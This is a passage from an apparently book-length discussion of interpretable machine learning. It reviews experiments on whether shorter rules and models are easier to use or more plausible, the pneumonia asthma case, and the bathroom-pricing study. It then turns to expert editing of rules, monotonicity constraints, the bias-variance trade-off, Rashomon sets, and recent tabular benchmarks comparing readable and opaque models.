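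Huysmans and colleagues found that readers gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident with larger models. They concluded that a model loses its practical value beyond some level of complexity, though the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the study does not report what its participants knew about the subject, so unfamiliar material may have been part of the difficulty. Piltaver and colleagues also found that larger decision trees were harder to use. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices in which people had more trouble predicting the output of longer weighted sums. The evidence mostly supports keeping a model short when people need to work out what it will do.

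### Models that experts find too short

Alex Freitas argued in the position paper *Comprehensible Classification Models* (2013) that size should not be the only measure of comprehensibility. Size doesn't reflect what a model's tests mean, and a learner that minimises it may produce models that users find too simple. A very compact description can also be hard to use. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim borrow Randall Munroe's example of directions that tell a driver to take every left turn except those onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. These directions might be shorter than a list of turns, but few drivers would prefer them.

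In a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, medical experts disliked the rules from a decision tree because they contained too few conditions. They preferred a naive Bayes classifier, which showed the weight of every variable as evidence for or against the diagnosis. An expert who always considers ten things about a patient has reason to wonder why a model considers only two. The baseball fans also seem to have disliked equations with only two or three variables, perhaps for the same reason.

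Whether a shorter model is easier to understand seems to depend on what the reader already knows. Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson (2011) showed 100 students pairs of models and asked which was more understandable. The students chose the larger models for data on labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about, and the smaller ones for data on fitting contact lenses, which they were expected to know little about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps and variables can make a decision clearer to someone who knows what they mean. With only two data sets, we can't be sure that knowledge caused the difference, but if it did, experiments about imaginary aliens will overstate how much length bothers an expert.

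### Do longer rules seem less plausible?

Fürnkranz and colleagues studied plausibility separately from ease of use in five online experiments, in which 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements. They considered a model more plausible if a user was more likely to accept it, so their measure is close to the one Pazzani studied, users' willingness to use a model.

In the main experiment, each participant saw a short and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, both rules predicted that a mushroom is edible. The short rule tested only smell, while the long one tested the gills, the stalk, the number of rings and the colour of the spores. Participants rated their preference on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one rule to strongly preferring the other. The table shows the correlation between the difference in length and the preference, where a positive number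 means that people favoured longer rules. The last column comes from repeating the experiment with participants who had shown that they understood "and" in its logical sense.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Correlation | Correlation after the test of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 0.05 | – |
| Quality of living in a city | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 | – |
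| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The correlations for cities and mushrooms in the first experiment were statistically significant, and the other two were close to zero. None of the four topics showed any sign that people found shorter rules more plausible. The evidence that they find longer rules more plausible is weaker. The strongest result rests on ten pairs of rules, and the significance test treats the 250 judgements of those pairs as independent. A different ten pairs might have given a different correlation.

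The participants were also not experts. Fürnkranz and colleagues deliberately chose topics that people could understand but not judge reliably, so that they would have to rely on general impressions. A mycologist would know whether smell is enough to identify a poisonous mushroom, and would not need such impressions.

### Why a longer rule might appeal

One candidate explanation is the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who as a student had cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But the extra detail makes the description resemble Linda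 more, and people seem to judge probability by resemblance.

The comparison with rules is not exact. Adding a test to a rule can't increase the number of cases that match, but it can increase the share of those cases that the rule gets right. A participant who had no figures for either rule could reasonably guess that the one with four tests was more accurate. The guess was usually wrong in these experiments, but it was not a logical mistake like the one about Linda.

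Some people may also misread "and" in a rule. Inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party means inviting both groups, not only the colleagues who are also friends. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each added test makes it cover more cases. When Fürnkranz and colleagues added questions to screen out this misreading, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms. But the share of people who failed the entry quiz also rose, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The added questions may have removed careless participants as well as those who misread "and", so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the misreading.

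Figures printed next to a rule can mislead as well. Rule learners often report a rule's support, in this case the number of cases that match it, and its confidence, the share of those cases it predicts correctly. One pair of film rules looked like this:

| Rule | Films that match | Correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language films are bad | 995 | 518 | 52% |
| English-language films from 2010 are bad | 55 | 29 | 53% |

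The standard error of the second confidence is about seven percentage points, so the one-point difference between the rules is too small to be meaningful. The first rule's estimate is much more reliable, with a standard error of 1.6 points. When participants saw these figures, their preferences correlated with confidence (0.24) but not with support (−0.08). Without the figures, their preferences correlated with neither. Longer rules usually match fewer cases and can fit them more closely, so readers who ignore support will tend to favour long rules whose high confidence is due to chance. A printed range, such as 40% to 66% for the second rule, might be harder to ignore, but the experiment did not include one.

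A longer rule also has more chances to include a condition the reader considers relevant. Fürnkranz and colleagues had other participants rate the relevance of individual conditions. Except in the traffic accident data, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition was rated higher, and this mattered more than the average rating of its conditions. If each condition independently has a 20% chance of seeming relevant to a reader, a rule with four conditions has a 59% chance of containing at least one that does. This could help a bad rule gain acceptance, because one sensible condition may distract from a perverse one in the same rule.

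The evidence for familiarity is weaker. People who must guess which of two cities is larger tend to choose the one they have heard of, such as Hong Kong over Chongqing, even though Chongqing has several times as many inhabitants. Readers might similarly trust a rule that mentions a familiar term. The researchers estimated a term's familiarity from the number and importance of links to its Wikipedia article, and found no significant correlation with plausibility. Familiarity may have little effect, or links may be a poor measure of it.

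Readers also seem to notice whether the tests in a rule belong together. Paulheim found that people accepted a rule about quality of living that combined being a European capital of culture with having many book publishers. They trusted a rule less if it combined the cultural title with the number of airlines founded in the city. Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen (2014) then changed a rule learner to favour tests whose names are close in meaning, using a database of word relationships. The rules became more coherent without a significant loss of accuracy. As with monotonicity constraints, this was possible because many alternative tests separated the classes about equally well.

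### When a model is easy to use but not convincing

The alien and mushroom experiments don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. In the alien experiments, every added line took time to read, while in the mushroom experiments, participants only had to choose the rule that seemed more believable. A designer who relied on response times would cut tests that they might keep if they relied on plausibility judgements.

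Ratings and performance have also diverged within single studies, as they seem to have when students tried to predict a neural network's output on film reviews. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Adrian Bussone and colleagues, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but reduced trust. Trust ratings alone would have made the detailed explanations look like a clear improvement.

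### Separating classes and describing them

People disagree about length partly because rules serve two purposes. In 1983, Michalski distinguished discriminative rules from characteristic rules. A discriminative rule gives just enough to tell one class from the others, such as "if an animal has a trunk, it is an elephant." A characteristic rule runs in the other direction, from the class to the features its members share. For example, "if an animal is an elephant, it is heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk." The discriminative rule is quicker to apply, but someone who had never seen an elephant would learn very little from it.

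Most rule learners, including FOCL and RIPPER, learn discriminative rules, because they add tests mainly to exclude negative examples. If nearly all the positives pass a test but many negatives do too, the test excludes few negatives and the learner usually leaves it out, even though it may check for what a doctor considers the most typical symptom of the disease.

The two mushroom lists show the effect of putting more emphasis on keeping positive examples. The 11-rule list comes from a standard way of scoring tests, and most of its rules have one test, such as a foul smell. The seven-rule list comes from what Julius Stecher and colleagues call an inverted heuristic, which gives more weight to how many positive examples a test keeps. Its first rule matches 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and has five tests, including a white veil, closely spaced gills and a single ring. Fürnkranz and colleagues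 think these longer rules look more convincing, although the shorter ones are easier to apply.

Long rules are harder for people to use for prediction, because every added test takes time to check and a patient with an atypical or missing value will not match the rule. In 2003, in work on coronary heart disease, Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač suggested keeping the short rule for prediction and listing "supporting factors" next to it. These are variables that the rule does not use but whose values differ markedly between the classes. For the hospital, a rule might predict a long stay for patients who are older than 65 and had at least one admission, with a note that such patients are also more often frail or confused. The medical experts in the 2003 study found rules more plausible with these factors. Because the factors do not change any prediction, a doctor can ignore them when applying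 the rule and use them when deciding whether to believe it.

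## Do people find the errors in a model they can read?

A doctor who doesn't believe a model may have noticed a real mistake, and finding mistakes is one of the main reasons to build models that people can read. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and analyzes its data again.

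Neural networks made the best predictions, with a ranking accuracy (AUC) of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a rule learner, which was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia than other patients. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment greatly lowered their risk. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home without that treatment.

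### Repairing the pneumonia model

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by removing the asthma variable, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive more intensive care and so appear to be at low risk. So the researchers rejected the networks and chose logistic regression. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but they could easily change that to zero or a positive number.

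Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 of the patients. An additive model uses a curve for each variable instead of a single weight, then adds up the patient's values on the curves. Their version, which also included ten pairs of variables, had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. In this model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk.

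Suppose a patient's other variables give a risk of 10%, and asthma subtracts 0.5 from the sum (an invented figure). The logistic formula then gives 6.3%. Deleting the asthma term returns the risk to 10%, and changing it to +0.5 raises the risk to 15.5%. The data give little indication of which is right, because few patients with asthma went without intensive care. The data also can't confirm that a repair is an improvement, because the patients in the test set received the same care as those in the training set. A repaired model will probably look slightly less accurate on the test set even if it is safer to use. Caruana and colleagues give no accuracy figure for a repaired model. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) adds that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers, who can assume that patients will receive the usual care.

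The curves also showed a lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. The curve for heart rate was nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The records gave a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because zero stood for a normal or unmeasured rate.

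The people on the original project found the asthma problem and chose a readable model, but they did not recognise the problems with lung disease and chest pain. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) asked what other bad patterns the rule learner had missed. The case shows that reading a model can expose a fault, but we can't infer from it how often this happens, because people don't report faults they haven't noticed.

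### Flats with too many bathrooms

To measure how often readers notice a mistake, researchers need a model whose mistakes they already know. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used an equation for the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York:

price = −$260,000 + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

The equation explains 82% of the variation in prices, but it does not use the number of bedrooms. For a one-bedroom flat of 726 square feet, it predicts a price of $816,000 with one bathroom and $1,516,000 with three. Few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a flat that size.

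The researchers recruited members of the public online and randomly assigned them to different versions of the model. Some got the two-variable equation and others got one with eight variables, and half of each group could see the coefficients. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat, and the two equations gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every flat. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

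In the first experiment, participants practised by estimating the prices of ten flats, learning the true price after each estimate. For each of the next twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

People who saw the equation with two coefficients were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so by that measure it was the most comprehensible version. But they didn't follow it more closely on the ordinary flats than people who saw the eight-variable model without its coefficients, although following it would have reduced their errors. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. The researchers repeated the experiment with several changes:

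| Experiment | Participants | Change from the first experiment | Effect of visible coefficients on the three-bathroom flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Estimates closer to the model's price (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Estimates closer to the model's price (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated all prices before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
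| 4, no warning | 397 | Participants did not guess the model's prediction | Estimates closer to the model's price (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with warning | 403 | The same, with a message about the unusual rooms | No significant difference (p = 1.00) |

Based on the test statistics, the significant differences were probably about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Seeing the coefficients therefore made people somewhat worse at correcting the model, but did not make them accept its price outright.

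The researchers invented the three-bathroom flat, so it has no true price. The other unusual flat was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-variable equation valued it at $1,190,000, far more than it sold for. In the first two experiments, people without a model estimated its price better than people with one, and people who saw the coefficients had larger errors than those who did not. In the first experiment, however, the estimates did not differ significantly in how far they were from the model's prediction. This is hard to reconcile with the difference in errors, because an estimate between the sale price and the model's prediction can only get further from the sale price by getting closer to the prediction.

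Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the coefficients gave them too much to look at. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation. People who had already estimated the price themselves had a reason to look at the flat closely, and the others learned from the warning what to look for. Participants who saw eight coefficients also had the worst results on the ordinary flats in the first two experiments. The eight-coefficient equation gave the total number of rooms a negative coefficient to correct for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and the researchers suggest some participants may have taken this for a mistake.

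These experiments tested people who were using a model rather than checking one. Nobody asked them whether $350,000 was a sensible amount for a bathroom. The researchers studied the equation and used this coefficient to work out which flats it would overprice. A hospital therefore can't rely on doctors to notice a model's faults while treating patients, but someone whose job is to look for faults may still benefit from being able to read the model.

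### Looking for faults in curves

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked people where a model was wrong. They trained an additive model on too little data, so some of its curves were implausible. For example, it predicted that people would hire more bicycles in very strong wind. The 42 participants made business decisions in their jobs but needed no special knowledge of bicycle hire. They knew the model was imperfect, and they practised with its curves on 16 cases, including eight chosen because the model predicted them badly. After each case, participants learned the true number of bicycles hired.

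On new cases, participants' predictions were off by 99 bicycles on average, and the model's by 121. But when participants had to choose which of six ranges of a variable contained a large fault, they were right only about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Everyone saw the curves, so we can't tell whether people improved on the model by reading it, by learning from the true numbers, or by using common sense about the weather. Half the participants could also ask a chatbot about the model, while the others had written answers to common questions. The chatbot made no significant difference.

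Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, used a better model of the same data and showed its curves to some participants but not others. The 280 participants had an average error of 108.8 bicycles if they had seen the curves and 115.9 if they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Seeing the curves also had little effect on whether people chose to use the model, whereas letting them change its predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose it from 51% to 74%. Participants saw the curves only once, before making their predictions, so keeping the curves on the screen might have helped more.

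Neither study's participants were experts. Six clinicians took part in the 2025 study of prostate cancer, but the researchers asked them to choose the better of two predictions rather than to look for faults.

### When experts can change the rules

Witschel, Laurenzi and colleagues (2023), in *An Early Warning System that combines Machine Learning and a Rule-Based Approach*, showed learned rules to medical experts and let them make changes. The data were 16,670 diary entries by 266 cancer patients. The researchers wanted to warn patients up to three days before they needed an unplanned visit to a doctor or hospital. Only 166 of the entries were from the three days before such a visit.

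One expert first looked at some examples and wrote his own rules, which matched none of the 166 entries. A rule learner that treated a missed case as ten times worse than a false alarm found 47 of them in cross-validation, with 263 false alarms. These results may be too optimistic, because neighbouring entries by the same patient are similar and could have been split between the training and test data.

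Two experts then reviewed the 12 best learned rules. They accepted three, rejected three and modified six. One rule predicted a visit if a patient's wellbeing was below 75 out of 100 and the diagnosis mentioned a clip marker, which shows surgeons the position of a breast tumour that has shrunk during chemotherapy. The experts expected these patients to feel unwell, so they thought a warning made sense only if wellbeing had been falling for several days and the patient also had nausea or fatigue.

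For four of the modified rules, the experts changed the action instead of the conditions. One of these rules picked out patients in palliative care, who needed more help at home, not a visit to the doctor. The experts had found a problem that no accuracy figure could reveal. The program was learning to predict unplanned visits, but some situations require action other than a visit.

Witschel and colleagues do not report accuracy after the changes. Some of the new conditions required variables that did not exist yet, such as the trend in wellbeing, and testing the new kinds of warning would require different outcomes. The experts' changes also might not improve the predictions, since the rules the expert wrote himself had found nothing.

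Nair (2023), in *Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input*, gives an expert's rules to the learner before training. The method extends the column generation approach of Dash and colleagues by minimising

errors + c × n × number of expert rules left out

where n is the number of training cases and c sets how strongly the program should favour the expert's rules. With 1,000 patients and c = 0.05, leaving out an expert rule adds 50 to the total. The program therefore drops the rule only if doing so reduces the errors by more than 50.

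Nair tested this on the noughts and crosses data. With only 5% of the boards, the program had a median accuracy of 59% without help and was always right when given rules for all eight winning lines. Correct knowledge can therefore help a lot when data are scarce, but a doctor's rules, unlike those of a game, may be wrong. In a second test, on 1,783 intensive care admissions with suspected sepsis, the program predicted which patients would survive for 30 days. Adding rules about drug treatment, based on earlier research, made the predictions no worse and improved them slightly at one size limit. Nair warns that nobody had validated the resulting rules clinically.

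An expert can edit an additive model by redrawing one of its curves. In 2022, Zijie Wang, Rich Caruana and others introduced GAM Changer, a program for doing this on screen. A change affects measured accuracy more when it applies to more patients. In the pneumonia model, for example, risk appeared to fall after age 100. Caruana later corrected this with a monotonicity constraint, which could hardly affect overall accuracy because so few patients were that old.

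### Can a sensible model hide bad data?

People noticed the asthma rule because it lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. If the project had started with a monotonicity constraint under which asthma could only raise the risk, the rule learner would have discarded the test, and a regression would probably have given asthma a weight of zero. The patient in the earlier example would then have a predicted risk of 10%, which looks reasonable but may be far too low for someone the hospital is about to send home. Nobody would have had a reason to ask how hospitals had treated such patients, or to look for the same problem with chest pain. A constraint can therefore remove the evidence of a problem in the data without correcting the data.

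Constraints that take the expected direction of an effect from the data would have left the asthma effect visible. Patients with asthma had a lower risk than patients in general, so both the independent sign bias and the restriction to globally predictive tests would have allowed it. These constraints instead hide sign changes that occur when other variables enter the model. In the kidney stone data, such a change was the clue that different kinds of patient had received the two operations.

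One rule in Nair's sepsis model may be faulty even though it looks sensible. It predicts survival for patients who received both vancomycin and metronidazole, which agrees with the expert input about combining treatments, so a doctor who expects the combination to help has little reason to question it. But the variables record drugs given at any time during the stay, and a patient who dies on the first day has less time to receive both. The rule could therefore predict survival partly because survivors were there long enough to get both drugs.

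Unconstrained models can also have faults that look sensible. The coefficient for bathrooms, for example, had the expected sign. In the pneumonia data, patients whose blood urea had not been measured or was assumed to be normal had a recorded level of zero, and the model predicted a low risk for them. Since high urea is a bad sign, the curve looks roughly as a doctor would expect, even though most patients at its lower end have no measured value.

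### Reporting violations before removing them

An analyst can keep the warning signs and still give doctors a model they will accept, by doing the work in this order:

1. Fit the model without constraints.
2. List every test, coefficient or stretch of a curve that contradicts an expectation, with the number of cases behind it and the increase in error if it is removed.
3. Ask an expert whether each one could come from a mistake in the records, a missing variable, chance, or a wrong expectation.
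4. Correct what can be corrected, constrain the rest, and keep the list with the finished model.

Caruana's correction for patients over 100 followed roughly this order, since he saw the fall in risk before he removed it. Vallon and colleagues also trained models on the prostate cancer data with and without constraints, and could compare the curves. Witschel and colleagues cite work by Gennatas and colleagues, who improved a rule-based model by studying where its assessments of clinical risk differed from those of human experts.

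The list of violations could be too long to be useful. The longer rule lists in the dementia study had about 12 violations each, and the lasso model of height had 6,698. Most of these may be due to chance, and an expert who has dismissed fifty of them may dismiss the important one too. Sorting the violations by strength of statistical evidence would help, because a near-tie between two tests would then come near the bottom, and an effect like the one for asthma would rank higher if it rested on enough patients. Experts may also invent a reason for a wrong sign, as the economists did for one caused by reversed coding.

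The evidence for both the objection and the reply is indirect. The pneumonia case shows that a violation can lead people to a fault in the data, but it doesn't show that they would have missed the fault in a constrained model. The warning in the fourth experiment on flat prices suggests that people correct a model better when someone points out what is unusual. However, that warning identified the exact feature that made the model fail, whereas a list of violations would mix real faults with accidents. To test this directly, researchers could put a known fault into a set of records, then give some experts only the constrained model and others the same model with the list of violations. They could then count how many experts in each group found the fault and how many sound results each group rejected.

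## What do these constraints cost in predictive accuracy?

Constraints have had mixed effects on predictive accuracy so far. Monotonicity constraints left the dementia rules as accurate as before. Sign constraints lowered the error of most regressions but raised it on the housing data. Text classifiers with named features did well on sentiment but badly on fake news. The effect varies because a constraint removes one kind of error but may add another.

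### Bias and variance

Suppose we could draw many training sets from the same population and fit a model to each. The models would make different predictions for the same new case. Bias is the gap between the average of these predictions and the true expected outcome, and variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. For squared error,

expected error on a new case = noise + bias² + variance

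Noise is the part of the outcome that no model with these variables could predict. A constraint makes models fitted to different samples more alike, which lowers the variance. A constraint that rules out the true relationship also adds bias.

A single coefficient is enough to show the trade. Let the predictor and the noise each have a variance of 1, and let the true coefficient be β. With n cases, the ordinary estimate has a standard error of about 1/√n and so adds 1/n to the error. Now suppose an expert says that the coefficient can't be negative, and the program replaces every negative estimate with zero. Writing t for β√n, the added error becomes

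[Φ(t) − tφ(t) + t²Φ(−t)] / n

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. The table gives the added error when the true coefficient is 0.2, so that the expert is right, and when it is −0.2.

| Cases | No constraint | Correct constraint | Wrong constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.076 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.040 |

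The correct constraint never reduces accuracy here, because it only moves negative estimates closer to the true value, which is positive. With ten cases it removes more than a third of the added error, and with a hundred it removes almost none. The prostate cancer models followed the same pattern: accuracy improved with 100 or 200 patients but not in larger samples.

With ten cases even the wrong constraint helps, because the ordinary estimate is so unstable that zero is often a better guess. As the data grow, the error added by the constraint settles at 0.04, and more data will not reduce it. That is only 4% more error when the noise is 1, which an analyst could easily miss. The added error grows with the square of the coefficient, so the same mistake about a coefficient of −1 would double the total error. A soft constraint avoids most of this. By 400 cases the estimate is typically four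 standard errors below zero, so a program that lifts the constraint when the evidence against it is strong would usually lift it.

Limits on size work in the same way. If the predictors are uncorrelated, dropping a variable replaces a variance of 1/n with a squared bias of β², which improves predictions when β² is less than 1/n. With 25 cases, we should drop variables whose coefficients are below 0.2, but with 10,000 cases only those below 0.01. A limit of five variables may therefore not reduce accuracy at all in a small study but reduce it considerably in a large one. Doubling the variance of the noise has the same effect as halving the number of cases. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) similarly argues, by different reasoning, that anyone who suspects noise in a data set can expect simpler models to perform well.

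### How many models fit the same data

One reason to expect a readable model with nearly the same accuracy is that many models usually fit the same data set. In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) counted them for a small artificial problem. Each case had five yes-or-no features, and it was positive if X, Y and Z were all true or if A and B were both true. In each of 100 trials, they picked 20 of the 32 possible cases at random and used a massively parallel computer to build every decision tree that classified all 20 correctly.

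Pazzani and colleagues later put the total at over 25,000 trees that fitted the data perfectly, of which about 20 had five tests or fewer. Only about 400 of the trees also classified the other 12 cases correctly, and all of those had at least eight tests, the fewest that can express the concept.

Among the trees that fitted the training data, the smallest were often not the most accurate. When the smallest had six tests, a randomly chosen tree with eight tests was more accurate 56% of the time and equally accurate another 21%. Over all the trials, the smallest tree was still a better choice than a tree larger by any fixed number of tests, and for two simpler concepts the smallest trees had the lowest error. Murphy and Pazzani concluded that a learner with no relevant knowledge should prefer simple hypotheses, but that prior knowledge is the only reliable way to learn complicated ones. The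 training sets were tiny and free of errors, so the exact figures don't carry over to hospital records.

### Rashomon sets

Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but about equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set of a class of models contains every model whose training error is within ε of the best one in the class:

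error of the model ≤ lowest error in the class + ε

Murphy and Pazzani's trees are the Rashomon set for ε = 0. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains simple models. It may also contain models that obey monotonicity constraints, which would explain why the constraints did not make the dementia rules less accurate.

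The intuition comes from sampling. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are accurate and 526 are simple. If the simple models were a random sample of the class, the probability that at least one is accurate would be 99.5%. If only 100 models in the class were accurate, that probability would fall to 41%.

Real simple models are not a random sample, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a version with different assumptions. It assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within some small distance δ, and that the error changes smoothly, so nearby models have similar errors. If we choose models in the set far enough apart that the balls of radius δ around them don't overlap, each ball contains a different simple model, which is about as accurate as the model at the centre. A larger Rashomon set has room for more of these balls, so it contains more simple models.

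The theorem depends mostly on its assumption about distance. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and data people use in practice. A model that is simple in the theorem's sense may also be hard to read. A decision tree can approximate any smooth function if it has enough leaves, but the standard bound on its error with N leaves and d variables shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d). With ten variables, halving that bound takes about a thousand times as many leaves. So the theorem gives a reason to look for a readable model but doesn't guarantee finding one.

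Testing for a large Rashomon set takes less computation than searching for a provably optimal rule list. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods first. If they all predict about equally well, as they did on the dementia data, and none overfits, the set may be large and the search worthwhile. They also tried model classes of increasing complexity on 52 public data sets. Each time, training error fell at first, then levelled off as the share of accurate models in the class began to shrink. The complexity at that turning point was often a good choice.

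### Rules with a single variable

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, had already measured how much accuracy an extremely simple model loses. His program, 1R, picks one variable, divides it into intervals if it is numerical, and predicts a class for each value or interval. On 16 data sets, he compared it with the decision trees of C4, his name for a 1990 version of C4.5. The table gives the test accuracy for seven of these data sets and the share of cases in the most common class.

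| Data set | Most common class | 1R | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 54.5% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
| Breast cancer | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Thyroid disease | 95.2% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Votes in Congress | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| The same, without the best variable | 61.4% | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2% | 81.0% | 97.5% |
| Chess endgames | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

On average, 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4. Without the chess and soybean datasets, the gap was 3.1 points. C4's trees tested an average of only 2.3 variables per case, so in use they were not much more complicated than a single rule.

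Some of the gaps are small because neither method learned much. On the breast cancer data, 1R did worse than always predicting the more common class, and C4 beat that baseline by less than two points. The gap is large on the chess data, where nearly all of the variables have only two values and no single one predicts the class well, but a tree can classify almost every position by combining them. Holte considered at least nine of the data sets typical of practical problems, but he also recognised a class of hard problems, such as predicting the structure of a protein, for which nobody should expect a simple rule to work.

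### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

C4 is no longer a demanding standard. Current comparisons use boosted trees and tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained to make predictions for a new table without the usual fitting. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked 1,053 data sets by hand and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, with 500 to 250,000 training cases each. They compared 16 kinds of model, including linear models and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model of the kind that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data, but no rule learner.

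*TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new foundation model, includes a TabArena ranking of 99 methods, many of them versions of the same model with different amounts of tuning. The three linear versions are near the bottom, with average ranks between 96 and 98. The ranking also gives each method's improvability, which *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the method's own, averaged over data sets. Improvability is 39% for the better linear versions and about 12% for a typical method in the middle of the table. These figures suggest that an ordinary modern method has roughly 30% less error than a linear model. The comparison with the best method is stricter because the best method can differ between data sets and nobody knows in advance which it will be.

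The opaque models have also improved. Erickson and colleagues found that an earlier foundation model, TabPFNv2, was clearly the best on the 33 data sets it could handle, which had at most 10,000 training cases each. *TabPFN-3* (2026), its developers' report on a successor, claims better results than boosted trees tuned for eight hours on 13 large data sets, some with a million rows. The strength on small data matters here because constraints should help most when samples are small. A network trained in advance on many tables may already have learned what real relationships look like, which would reduce variance without an expert. If so, a constrained regression can be more accurate than an ordinary one and still less accurate than the network.

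Additive models seem to lose less accuracy than linear ones. The additive model for pneumonia was slightly more accurate than random forests. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that EBM is competitive with boosted trees on several common data sets, though the paper takes its figures from the documentation of the software package that provides EBM.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods with one another on 216 data sets. It included no opaque model, so its results show which kinds of simplicity reduce accuracy, but not how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model. On the 137 regression problems, EBM ranked first, followed by methods that search for a short formula, learn smooth curves or add products and powers of the variables to a lasso. Linear regression, the lasso and decision trees came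 last. On the 79 classification problems, EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes did poorly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them.

Sparsity itself reduced accuracy very little in that comparison. The lasso predicted about as well as ordinary regression with fewer variables. Provably optimal sparse trees were only slightly less accurate than larger trees from a greedy learner, although they took about a hundred times as long to train. Restricting models to straight-line relationships reduced accuracy more. Linear models fell furthest behind where the relationship was curved, and all the methods did about equally well when one variable correlated strongly with the outcome. The short formulas did relatively worse as the number of cases grew, as we would expect if a fixed limit on complexity adds a bias that more data can't remove.

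### Is there a trade-off?

In her 2018 paper, Rudin argued that for structured data with meaningful variables, complex models often predict no better than simple ones. On records from Broward County, three short rules did about as well as random forests or COMPAS, which supports her claim. A comparison of additive models by Kruschel and others also supports it, and Billa and colleagues describe that comparison as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The linear models in TabArena, which were also fitted to structured data, are evidence against her claim.

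These results conflict less than they seem, because "readable" covers very different models. An additive model may use curves to recover much of the accuracy that a weighted sum loses, and an expert can still inspect each curve. But a model with forty curves and some interactions won't fit on a card, and a nurse can't add it up at the bedside. Rudin's claim is most convincing for noisy outcomes such as rearrest, where even the best methods are wrong a third of the time and a more complex model can't do much better. It is least convincing for data like the chess endgames, where combinations of many variables determine the outcome exactly.

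The standard of comparison also changes as methods improve. A Rashomon set contains the models whose error is within ε of the lowest error, so if a new method lowers that error by more than ε, every model that only just qualified drops out. A 2018 claim that simple models matched the best available ones therefore needs checking against the models of 2026.

### Tuning, variables and measures

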